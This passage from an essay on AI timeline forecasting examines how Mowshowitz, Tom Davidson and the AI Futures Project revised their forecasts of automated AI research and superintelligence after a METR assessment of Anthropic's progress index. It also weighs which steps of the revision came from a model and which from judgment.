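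Forecasters had some reason to wait for METR. A company's statement about its own progress is weaker evidence than an outside team's check, especially when the statement draws on staff surveys. METR also added an estimate of AI's share, which an index of benchmark scores cannot provide. But the index figures were public, and Mowshowitz's criticism is correct for anyone who accepted Anthropic's figure of 1.7 in the autumn, because METR's 1.9 gave them little reason to change their forecast by years.

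Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also worried that some people had gone too far and were treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He put the probability of SAR in 2027 not far below 50%. His small revision is what a model-based forecaster should make after an expected result. To confirm that he had expected the result, readers would need a dated probability from before the assessment, the kind of record critics asked Yudkowsky for in 2022.

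### Other replies that month

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), who had earlier built the method of repeated trials, revised his views strongly toward AI fully automating AI research soon, but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion. In an intelligence explosion, progress would keep accelerating after that automation until it produced superintelligence.

He explained the difference by dividing the feedback loop into three stages:

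- More capable models do more research work. The recent gain was larger than he had expected, so he now considers this stage much stronger.
- More research work produces more total research effort, unless a shortage of computation for experiments holds it back. Progress had roughly doubled in speed without meeting this limit, which rules out the most pessimistic views, but the limit could still appear later. He revised this stage only slightly.
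- More research effort produces more capable models. Some recent progress came from research becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, so he raised his estimate of this stage a little.

Davidson notes that people who doubt AI's role in the acceleration must find another explanation for the faster progress, and should then revise the third stage more. His post passes the test of whether related forecasts fit together because it gives a reason for revising one belief more than another. But he describes the revisions only in words, so outsiders cannot recompute them.

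Other prominent people also changed their forecasts. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months, and that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in a letter of November 24 that 2027 could bring roughly three years' worth of AI progress. Aschenbrenner runs a hedge fund that bets on AI, so he has a financial interest in the subject. These forecasts concern different events, and several of the forecasters were responding to the same assessment, so the number of forecasts adds little to the evidence.

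*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on November 20, added evidence from METR's evaluations of public models, so it did not rely on Anthropic's internal data. The full title adds that the capabilities are "getting harder to measure". Public models may also miss part of the change. Mowshowitz had noted that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate, an argument that Anthropic's internal models made much harder to defend.

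### Which steps came from a model

The AI Futures Project's revision can be divided in the same way as the invented one in the previous section.

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times the earlier rate | Data, but 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions |
| AI's share of the acceleration | about 80% | METR's guess |
| AI-driven speedup | 1.7 | Arithmetic |
| SAR date from the filtered model | February 2027 | Model |
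| Overall SAR forecast | probably in 2027 | Judgment about how to weigh the methods |
| TED-AI before 2028 | 35% to 65% | Model and judgment |

The revision passes several of the tests. The group had stated in advance how unlikely the result was, and it published the model's answer alongside its own. Anyone with the model can repeat the filtering, or try it with 1.3 instead of 1.7, which would not be possible if the revision were a general reaction to impressive news.

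But the date is most sensitive at the points where the forecasters used judgment. If they had judged that AI caused half of the acceleration instead of 80%, they would have filtered on a speedup of 1.45, which was more likely under the August model. The model also has no rule for what to do when one of its predictions fails this badly. The forecasters had to decide whether to trust the filtered runs, the simpler extrapolations or neither, and their overall forecast for SAR is less extreme than the filtered median of February.

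The TED-AI forecast relies most on assumptions that the new evidence did not test. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving before 2028 and TED-AI a 50% chance. If TED-AI cannot come before SAR, she must think that TED-AI has about a 71% chance (50 ÷ 70) of arriving before 2028 if SAR does. The AI Futures Model includes a mechanism for such a fast step, but METR's assessment does not measure it.
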